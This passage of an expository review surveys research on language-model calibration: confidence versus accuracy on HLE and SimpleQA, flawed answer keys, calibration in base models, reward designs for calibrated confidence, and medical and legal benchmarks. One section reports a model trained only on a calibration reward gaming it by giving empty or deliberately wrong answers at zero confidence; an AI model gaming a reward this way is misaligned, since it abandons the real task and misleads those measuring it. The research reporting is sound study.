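OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on HLE than its predecessors, and Han and colleagues at Scale AI asked whether it was really better calibrated. The table extends the earlier random-number comparison for o1 to three more models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
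| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

o3 did no better than chance. It spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole scale, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy when they plotted the two in ten bins. Its calibration error was lower mainly because its average confidence was lower. They did not report AUROC, so the evidence on discrimination is visual.

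They then used GSM8K, where models get nearly everything right, to check for underconfidence. o3 was 96.7% accurate but had a mean confidence of only 84%, while o4-mini, o3-mini and o1 all had mean confidences of 99% or 100%. Asking o3 to justify its confidence removed most of the confidence scores below 50, although it never gave the justification.

Still, o3's confidence was 29 points lower on HLE than on GSM8K, and its accuracy was 76 points lower. Its confidence therefore fell 0.38 points for every point of accuracy lost, compared with 0.28 for o4-mini, 0.08 for o1 and 0.05 for o3-mini. So o3's confidence apparently did reflect how hard a benchmark was overall, even if it was no lower on the HLE questions that o3 got wrong.

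Random confidence becomes harder to beat as accuracy approaches 50%. For evenly spread random numbers and an accuracy of $a$, the RMS error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + (0.5-a)^2},$$

or about 29% when $a$ is between 45% and 55%. Of the five most accurate models with a calibration error on the November leaderboard, only the one with an error of 20% does better than this. The model in first place, at 39%, does worse.

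The published errors are probably a little too low. At o1's accuracy, the formula gives 51%, but Han and colleagues measured 45%. Their other three baselines are also 4 to 5 points below the formula's values. o1's published error of 83% is smaller than the 85-point gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy, which is impossible if the calculation covers every answer. Leaving out some of the most confident answers would produce both discrepancies.

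### Calibration within subgroups

A stricter standard, multicalibration, rules out the cancellation between easy and hard questions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Roughly, for every group $G$ and every confidence $p$,

$$\bigl|P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ G) - p\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

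where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. An algorithm can approach this standard by finding a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, shifting the confidence there, and repeating. For the 200 invented questions it would raise 70% to 90% on the easy half and lower it to 50% on the hard half.

A model can have an overall ECE of zero on HLE and still be miscalibrated within subjects. On the text questions, Phan and colleagues found that o3-mini answered 13.4% correctly overall, 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities. If its confidence were set to 13.4% on every question, its ECE would be zero, but it would be underconfident by about 5 points in mathematics and overconfident by about 8 in the humanities.

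Correcting confidence separately for each group normally requires labelled examples from that group. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a model that instead uses a few unlabelled questions from a new group to predict how to adjust confidence for that group. On MMLU, this reduced the calibration error of Google's PaLM 2 Large by 16% compared with temperature scaling.

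Such methods protect against selection only if the model can distinguish the selected questions from others. A model could learn to lower its confidence on graduate-level physics because it finds those questions hard. But it can't be calibrated on a set made up only of questions it will get wrong, because it would have to predict every mistake and assign each of those answers zero confidence.

### Wrong answer keys

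Keeping only the questions that models failed raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 3% of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and a model truly answers 90% correctly, it will be marked wrong on all 30 questions with a wrong key (assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the key) and on 97 of the rest. Of these 127 apparent failures, 24% have a wrong key.

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed, based on a third trainer's answers to 1,000 of them. These flaws could raise measured overconfidence by at most about 3 percentage points. Still, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, because they considered wrong and noisy labels a problem.

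The problem is much larger in HLE. Its reviewers did not have to verify a solution if checking it would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports unphysical or incorrect reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. These figures measure different things, but all of them are substantial.

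In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check and correct the benchmark, then tested models on the original and corrected versions. The table covers only text questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, corrected (%) | Calibration error, original (%) | Calibration error, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0 | 48.9 | 74 | 45 |
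| GPT-5.2 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 70 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 59 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3 | 43.1 | 83 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 70 | 28 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.2 | 48.5 | 79 | 44 |

After the errors were corrected, accuracy rose by 34 points on average and calibration error fell by 34. The two changes match closely because correcting an answer key, like improving the marking, doesn't change the models' confidence. When the wording of the questions was corrected, however, mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points.

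Across the whole text benchmark, the corrections raised accuracy by about 9 points and lowered calibration error by about the same amount. Judging by the size of these gains, the changed questions make up about a quarter of the total. Calibration error was still 32% to 63% after the corrections, so bad questions explain some, but not most, of the apparent overconfidence on HLE.

Even the 9 points may be too high, because Zhai and colleagues used model answers to help identify and repair faulty questions, which could have made the new keys more likely to match those answers. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the changed questions after correction but only 29% on the corrected benchmark as a whole. Either the new keys are biased towards model answers, or many of these questions were fairly easy and passed the original filter only because their keys were wrong. On the other hand, the experts could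 not settle another 689 of the 2,500 questions, so some errors probably remain.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Some questions have no single correct label, so measured calibration on them depends on how the dataset's makers chose one. Suppose 60% of annotators say that one sentence follows from another and 40% say it doesn't. One model gives "follows" a probability of 0.6, matching the annotators, and another gives it 0.95.

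| How the makers choose the label | Accuracy on many such examples | Model at 0.6 | Model at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | Underconfident by 40 points | Underconfident by 5 points |
| One annotator at random | 60% | Calibrated | Overconfident by 35 points |

Labeling by majority vote penalizes a model that represents human opinion correctly. It also makes that model look underconfident, whereas wrong answer keys tend to make models look overconfident, so disputed labels don't always affect calibration error in the way the hypothesis predicts.

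Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration metrics such as ECE are unsuitable for this kind of data, because they assume one valid label. They proposed comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers instead. This requires many labels per example, and ChaosNLI has 100 human judgments for each sentence pair.

It would be convenient if human disagreement also identified the examples that models find hard, but the link is weak. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared the two using 24 small BERT models and five language models with about a billion parameters each. These are rank correlations with the entropy of the human labels in ChaosNLI, which is higher when annotators are more divided:

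| Measure from the models | SNLI, small models | SNLI, larger models | MNLI, small models | MNLI, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that were wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Average uncertainty of the models | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

Models failed more often on examples that people disagreed about. On SNLI, an example that most of the small models got wrong had a 72% chance of being more disputed than one that most got right. On MNLI, the chance was 58%, not far above the 50% that would mean no relationship.

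Training on the full distribution of human labels instead of the majority label helped only a little. On the sentiment dataset DynaSent, it raised the correlation between the larger models' uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.12 to 0.20.

Mickus and colleagues also found that the models were often about as certain on examples that nearly all of them got wrong as on examples that nearly all got right, and were least certain where they were split. If large language models behave the same way, a filter that keeps only questions every model fails will tend to select confident, shared mistakes over questions that leave models unsure. Some of these apparent mistakes will come from disputed or wrong labels, but others will be real errors that a new model is likely to repeat with high confidence.

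## Can a model be often wrong and still well calibrated?

Yes. Base models, which learn only to predict text, can be close to calibrated even on questions they mostly get wrong, if confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. Training that rewards calibration can also cut ECE on hard data while barely changing accuracy. Low accuracy is therefore not enough to cause miscalibration. But much of the gain from such training seems to come from lowering confidence overall, which can worsen calibration on easy data.

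### Early evidence from base models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that when a large base model chooses between lettered options, the probability it gives each letter often matches how often that letter is right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite both for the now familiar finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. Question difficulty can't explain such a change, because the questions stay the same.

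### Agreement among fifty answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration extends to open-ended questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. They ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

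They used sampling-based confidence, drawing 50 answers per question. They grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the most frequent as the model's answer. They measured calibration with a smoothed ECE, set to behave much like ordinary ECE with bins 5 points wide.

Each model answered in a word or phrase and, separately, in a full sentence. On the two mathematics datasets, it also answered after writing out its reasoning. Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style.

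This includes SimpleQA, where small base models are usually wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B, on SimpleQA by asking it to reason and then state its confidence. Its accuracy was 13.5%, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 81 points. So the same model can look well calibrated or extremely overconfident on the same questions, depending on how researchers obtain its answers and confidence. Sampling probably works better because a model that doesn't know who won an obscure prize tends to name different people in different samples, which lowers agreement.

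Nakkiran and colleagues also plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy. For base models answering directly, they saw no correlation on any of the four datasets. But these calibration errors were all small, so much of the remaining variation is chance, and the small errors are better evidence than the lack of correlation. The plots also compare different models rather than one model on easier and harder questions. Still, calibration error was low both on school arithmetic and on questions selected for being hard, so a large effect of difficulty is unlikely.

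Other combinations of model and answer style were overconfident. Among these, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between overconfidence and accuracy, except that overconfidence can't exceed the error rate. Less accurate models could therefore be more overconfident, but they weren't consistently so.

### How pretraining could produce calibration

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the same $-\log p$ loss that classifiers minimize, except that $p is the probability of the text that actually follows. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by making every phrasing of its top answer somewhat less likely and every other answer more likely.

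If confidence is $q$ and accuracy is $a$, changing $q$ to $a$ reduces the average loss per question by

$$a\ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

This is zero only when $q = a$. The reduction in loss is 0.023 in the example and 0.037 for a model that is 20% confident and 10% accurate. The same 10 points of overconfidence therefore increase the loss more at 10% accuracy than at 60%, so minimizing the loss does not favor overconfidence on hard questions.

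Nakkiran and colleagues build their explanation on this idea. It has three steps, with different degrees of support.

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss | Proved, along with a version for models that are nearly calibrated |
| 2 | Pretraining makes all the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
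| 3 | The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed | Partly proved |

The third step is needed because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probability of its first word, before the phrasing is determined. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely its final answer is to be "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to this probability at each token needs only a small extra computation to make the adjustment, but they don't prove that training would find that computation.

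Under this explanation, a model can be often wrong and still well calibrated, because it only has to predict its own answers, not the correct ones. For example, it is enough for the model to predict that it will say "Paris" in 30% of its attempts, whether or not Paris is right.

The explanation also assumes that the model behaves as if it had been trained on questions like those in the test. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this assumption to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. A model can lower its loss on text that repeats a misconception by predicting the misconception, so low loss on such text doesn't imply good calibration against the truth.

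To test the explanation, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. With three answer styles, this gave 15 cases. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly, and calibration error was high, when the model reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. Fifteen related cases from one dataset can't establish the mechanism, but they are a useful check because the add-on never uses the correct answers.

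The same idea may explain why image classifiers are so often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often continue because accuracy is still improving. In the training run that Guo and colleagues described, test loss rose while the error rate fell, which is when this account predicts miscalibration.

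### Where the mechanism fails

The explanation covers only models trained with cross-entropy loss. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The closest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers, also with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than one trained further with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The kind of training therefore matters, not just whether a model has had more of it.

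Reasoning before answering can also break calibration, because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. On both mathematics datasets, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest majority of their attempts, or less. If a model gives the right answer to each problem in 70% of its attempts and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, its most frequent answer will nearly always be right. Accuracy is then close to 100% while confidence is 70%, so calibration error is about 30 percentage points.

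Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. This resembles the hard-easy effect, although the two datasets also differ in ways other than difficulty.

The evidence for calibrated base models comes mostly from short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* leaves open whether calibration at the level of meaning holds in reasoning with many dependent steps.

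### What happens when training rewards calibration

Researchers can test the strongest form of the hypothesis by changing how they train a model's confidence and checking whether calibration error falls while accuracy stays the same.

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess gets the same reward as a cautious one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 88% to more than 98%. The part of ECE from overconfident bins grew from 31 to 36 points, even though such training improves accuracy.

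Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only if the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. The first term grows with that chance, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

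Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They compared this model with one trained only for right answers, and tested both models on the original HotpotQA, the modified version and six other datasets. ECE is in points.

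| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary reward (%) | Accuracy, calibration reward (%) | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4 | 12.1 | 88 | 34 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 61 | 19 |
| GPQA | 39.5 | 41.5 | 60 | 16 |
| HotpotQA, modified | 46.0 | 44.4 | 54 | 8 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 60.8 | 38 | 6 |
| HotpotQA, original | 63.0 | 62.1 | 37 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 86.3 | 20 | 20 |
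| CommonsenseQA | 90.8 | 91.3 | 9 | 30 |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 100 on every dataset, as they would for a model that always stated complete certainty. The correlation between them is therefore almost exactly −1.

With the calibration reward, ECE fell steeply on all six datasets where accuracy was below 65%, while accuracy changed by no more than two points on five of them. The correlation across the eight datasets shrank to about −0.12. This is direct evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, because most of the calibration error disappeared while the model made about as many mistakes as before.

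The modified HotpotQA gives the clearest case of a model being often wrong but still fairly well calibrated. More than half the answers were wrong, but ECE was 8 points. AUROC was 0.80, so confidence also helped identify the wrong answers.

The results don't show that training taught the model to recognize hard datasets in general. ECE was lowest at around 60% accuracy and higher at both ends, and on CommonsenseQA it more than tripled. The model must have been mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, because its accuracy there was 91.3%, so overconfidence can account for less than 9 of the 30 points of ECE. If all the error on CommonsenseQA was underconfidence and all the error on SimpleQA was overconfidence, mean confidence was 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79 points.

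On the hardest unfamiliar datasets, lower confidence also helped the trained model more than better judgment about which answers were correct. On GPQA, a model that always gave a confidence equal to its overall accuracy on the dataset would have a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model, whose confidence varied between answers, scored slightly worse at 0.27. On SimpleQA, constant confidence would score 0.11, while the trained model scored 0.24.

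The calibration-trained model also had to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could explain part of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model for the same analysis on HotpotQA, its ECE fell only from 37 to 34 points. Removing the analysis from the calibration-trained model raised its ECE from 3 to 9, so the reward accounts for most of the difference. In versions of the experiment with OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B, calibration also improved at similar accuracy, although Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 23 points on HotpotQA.

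### Leaving the answers exactly as they are

When a separate system supplies the confidence, the model's accuracy can't change. Damani and colleagues trained such systems to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. One of them cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 37 to 9 points on HotpotQA and from 88 to 6 on SimpleQA, where accuracy stayed at 12.4%.

But the low calibration error on SimpleQA may be partly luck. The same system had an ECE of 42 points on CommonsenseQA and 63 on GSM8K, two datasets on which the model was usually right. The system seems to have given low confidence to many unfamiliar questions, which happened to suit SimpleQA because accuracy was lowest there. Constant certainty similarly happened to suit CommonsenseQA because accuracy there was high.

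A simpler correction can work when labelled examples from the same dataset are available. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with a value based on observed accuracy, without reversing the order of any two. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 62 to 3 points. The correction changed only the confidences, so the model made the same mistakes as before.

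Training the model itself can do more than raise or lower its confidence overall. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training reduced ECE from 38 to 5 points while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with that accuracy that gave every answer the same confidence would score 0.230 at best, so the trained model's confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree.

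### When a calibration reward makes a model less accurate

A model rewarded only for calibration can easily earn full reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it soon gave empty or trivial answers, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero.

Adding a reward for right answers prevents this only if the confidence penalty is not too large relative to the reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations are safe. If the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the reward, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected total reward of $2p^2 - p$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns more. With a logarithmic penalty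 of the same weight as the reward, the threshold is about 65%.

Hard questions are the most likely to fall below such a threshold. Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the modified HotpotQA and measured its percentage accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
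| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The doubled penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. If a study reported only ECE, readers could mistake this for better judgment. The ordinary Brier penalty barely changed accuracy at any difficulty level.

Tan and colleagues also compared safe rewards that penalize overconfidence to different degrees. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, accuracy on the hard questions stayed between 31% and 33% under all of them. Over the whole test set, the model was most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, and well calibrated with the Brier penalty. Changing the reward therefore changed calibration while accuracy on the hard questions stayed nearly the same. But a theoretically safe reward can still fail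 in practice. On another mathematics dataset, one lowered accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%.

Ma and colleagues found that the ordinary Brier penalty has a drawback too. On AIME 2024, it lowered ECE but noticeably reduced accuracy compared with the usual reward. They argue that when a model is overconfident, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence, so improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. Their method uses one reward for the reasoning and answer tokens and another for the tokens that state the confidence.

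On five mathematics benchmarks, this training method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had an average ECE of 13 points, compared with 44 for the original model. Part of that improvement comes from accuracy, which rose by 11.8%. If this figure is in percentage points, the rise in accuracy could explain at most about 12 points of the 31-point drop in ECE.

Training length also matters. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, accuracy peaked after about 400 steps and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. On one dataset, the only confidence values the trained model used were 0, 0.1 and 0.2. By contrast, *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on six benchmarks. But its method trains a model to rank right answers above wrong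 ones, which improves discrimination and does not necessarily bring confidence closer to accuracy.

### Teaching confidence to follow difficulty

A reward can correct average confidence without making confidence respond properly to difficulty. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. From MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

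They trace this to the confidence that models state before such training begins. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the outputs it produces, so it can't reward a low confidence that the model never states. Wang and colleagues prove that the adjustment for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Other things being equal, a value that appears once in 1,000 answers is adjusted a hundredth as much as one that appears once in 10.

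The remedy is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, a right answer has a target of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1. The targets for that question still average 0.2, the model's actual success rate.

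The fine-tuning data contains the same number of answers for each target value, so the model states low confidence often enough for later rewards to affect that behavior. The model learns to state low confidence in its wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning behind them. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this extra fine-tuning stage lowered calibration error and improved discrimination at comparable accuracy. It also strengthened the correlation between a model's mean confidence on a benchmark and its accuracy there.

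*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward for sampling-based confidence instead. The reward trains a model to give sampled answers that agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. In effect, it is meant to give a post-trained model the kind of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models.

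## Does the pattern hold in medicine, law, programming and other languages?

The pattern holds only in part. Language models answering medical exam questions were worst calibrated in the specialty where they made the most mistakes, and corrupting photographs of skin lesions raised both error rates and ECE. But medical models with nearly equal accuracy can differ twofold in ECE, and in one legal dataset ECE was higher where accuracy was higher. In a test on matching texts in 26 languages, calibration depended much more on the task than on the language. The evidence on law and programming is limited.

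Specialist domains are a separate test because a surgical or legal question differs from a general one in vocabulary, distance from the training data and often answer format, as well as in how often the model gets it right. Researchers who fine-tune a classifier know what data they used, but most developers of large language models don't publish their training data. A low score in preventive medicine could therefore mean that the questions are hard, that the model has seen little text on the subject, or that the answer key is disputable. So comparisons between domains are weak evidence about cause, but they show whether people working in a field should expect the pattern.

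### Medical questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of medical school exam questions. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. Dermatology had the highest accuracy and the lowest average ECE, 4.1 points. Social and preventive medicine had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE, 14.1 points, and the models were systematically overconfident in that specialty.

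Each specialty had only 100 questions, so chance could explain much of the lower figure but not most of the higher one. Boie and colleagues suggest that preventive medicine questions may have more ambiguous answers, but they did not control for difficulty or question style.

The pattern is weaker across models. These are averages over the 20 specialties:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error rate (%) | ECE (points) |
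|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 14.3 | 12.7 |

The correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.58, but with only six models, this is not clearly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini's ECE was 50% higher. Gemini 2.5's ECE almost equals its error rate, so its ECE is below 10 points only because the model made few mistakes.

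The difference in calibration between models with nearly equal accuracy is larger on surgical questions. *SurgiQ* (Al-Naji, Fazzari and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on 13,055 four-option questions and measured the calibration of three of the best, using the probabilities of the option letters. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and Meerkat-70B, both specialized for medicine, had accuracies of 65.5% and 65.2%, but their ECEs were 5.8 and 12.0 points. The general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-72B had an accuracy of 68.1% and an ECE of 3.6 points, and was slightly underconfident.

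Qwen2.5-72B was therefore better calibrated on surgery than any of the six commercial models on MedMCQA, although its accuracy was at least 16 points lower. The source of confidence probably matters here, since Boie and colleagues used stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities gave better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model tested on 2,487 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Smaller models were also worse calibrated, with adaptive calibration error below 10% for GPT-4o and above 40% for Phi-3-Mini.

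However, the low ECE on SurgiQ may not hold on cleaner questions. On 300 manually audited questions, surgeons scored 89.1% and the best model scored 51.3%, about 17 points below the best score on the full benchmark. If Qwen2.5-72B's mean confidence stayed at about 65% on those questions, the model was overconfident by at least 13 points.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 medical questions from 11 specialties, and measured confidence by how much ten sampled answers varied. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest accuracy (about 89%) but a worse Brier score than Llama 3.1 70B (about 85% accuracy). On questions about medical procedures, the hardest of six question types, the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate, at 71.5%, but also the worst calibrated. Low accuracy can't explain either result. Comparing easy and hard question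 types is less informative in this study, because its calibration score averages ECE with the Brier score, which changes with accuracy even in a calibrated model.

Low accuracy in Testoni and Calixto's results may not always mean that the questions were hard. In speech-language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35% on four-option questions, barely better than guessing. On the other four specialties from the same dataset, they scored between 57% and 93%. The subject may be that unfamiliar to the models, but a faulty answer key would produce the same scores.

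### Medical images

*MVC-Bench* reports mixed correlations between accuracy and ECE across nine datasets of retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. It tests models that match images with text descriptions, and calculates the correlation separately for each model and calibration method. The correlation was often negative, as the hypothesis predicts, with temperature scaling and two calibration methods applied during training. It was consistently positive with a training penalty based on the pretrained model's predictions.

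These correlations are based on very few data points. Only two of the datasets contain chest X-rays, and two points always lie on a line, so every X-ray correlation is either 1 or −1. With three datasets, a correlation has to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *MVC-Bench* therefore gives no good reason to expect a positive or a negative correlation in a new medical task.

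Another of its experiments is more informative because it keeps the model and the four retinal datasets the same and changes only the method of prompt tuning, which adapts a small set of prompt parameters to the task. One method, PromptSRC, had an average accuracy of about 72% and an ECE of about 11.5 points. Three others had similar accuracies (68% to 75%) but ECEs of only 3.5 to 4.8 points. However, the method with the lowest accuracy, ProGrad (66%), also had the highest ECE (23 points).

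Hekler and colleagues found that calibration results from web images don't transfer to medicine. They fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and BEiT) on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. On ImageNet, by contrast, ConvNeXt had been more accurate than ViT but worse calibrated.

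Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks had lower ECE on medical images because their architecture is better suited to local patterns in standardized images. But these networks were also more accurate on all four datasets, which could explain their lower ECE equally well. Across models, higher accuracy therefore went with lower ECE on medical images, the reverse of the relationship on web photographs.

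Hekler and colleagues also made the skin images harder by adding 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and black corners, at five levels of severity. ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis in a specialist domain, because the corruption changes the difficulty but not the diagnoses. On ImageNet, by contrast, corruption lowered the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues suspect the two networks were more robust there because of extensive pretraining on similar images, which medical datasets can't match. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning on medical images removed the underconfidence that both networks showed on ImageNet.

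### Law

In the most detailed legal study, models had higher ECE on disputed cases even though they were more accurate on them. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers can recognize that a French court has applied an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Two legal experts labelled 1,015 pairs of court passages and articles, and a third expert decided the 339 pairs on which they disagreed. The best classifier, a combination of four models, had an ECE of 15 points on the agreed pairs and 30 on the disputed ones. Every other model tested also had higher ECE on the disputed pairs.

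Floro and colleagues conclude that models remain confident while being wrong on difficult cases. Disputed pairs did produce more false alarms. When the correct label was "no", the classifier answered "yes" in 14.3% of disputed pairs and 8.4% of agreed ones. But it also missed many cases where an article applied, nearly all of them in agreed pairs. The accuracies below count both kinds of error, and the mean probabilities are calculated from the calibration results for each bin.

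| Pairs | Number | Accuracy (%) | Labelled "yes" (%) | Mean probability of "yes" (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 676 | 73 | 63 | 48 | 15 |
| Disputed | 339 | 83 | 7 | 37 | 30 |

ECE here compares the predicted probability of "yes" with the share of pairs labelled "yes", so it doesn't measure confidence in the chosen answer. Over all 1,015 pairs, the mean probability was about 45% and the share labelled "yes" was 44%. These figures no longer matched once the pairs were split by whether the first two experts agreed, because the third expert decided 93% of the disputes as "no". The classifier's probabilities were then too low for the agreed pairs and too high for the disputed ones. Most of the difference in ECE therefore comes from the different proportions of labels, the same label shift that affects accuracy-controlled comparisons.

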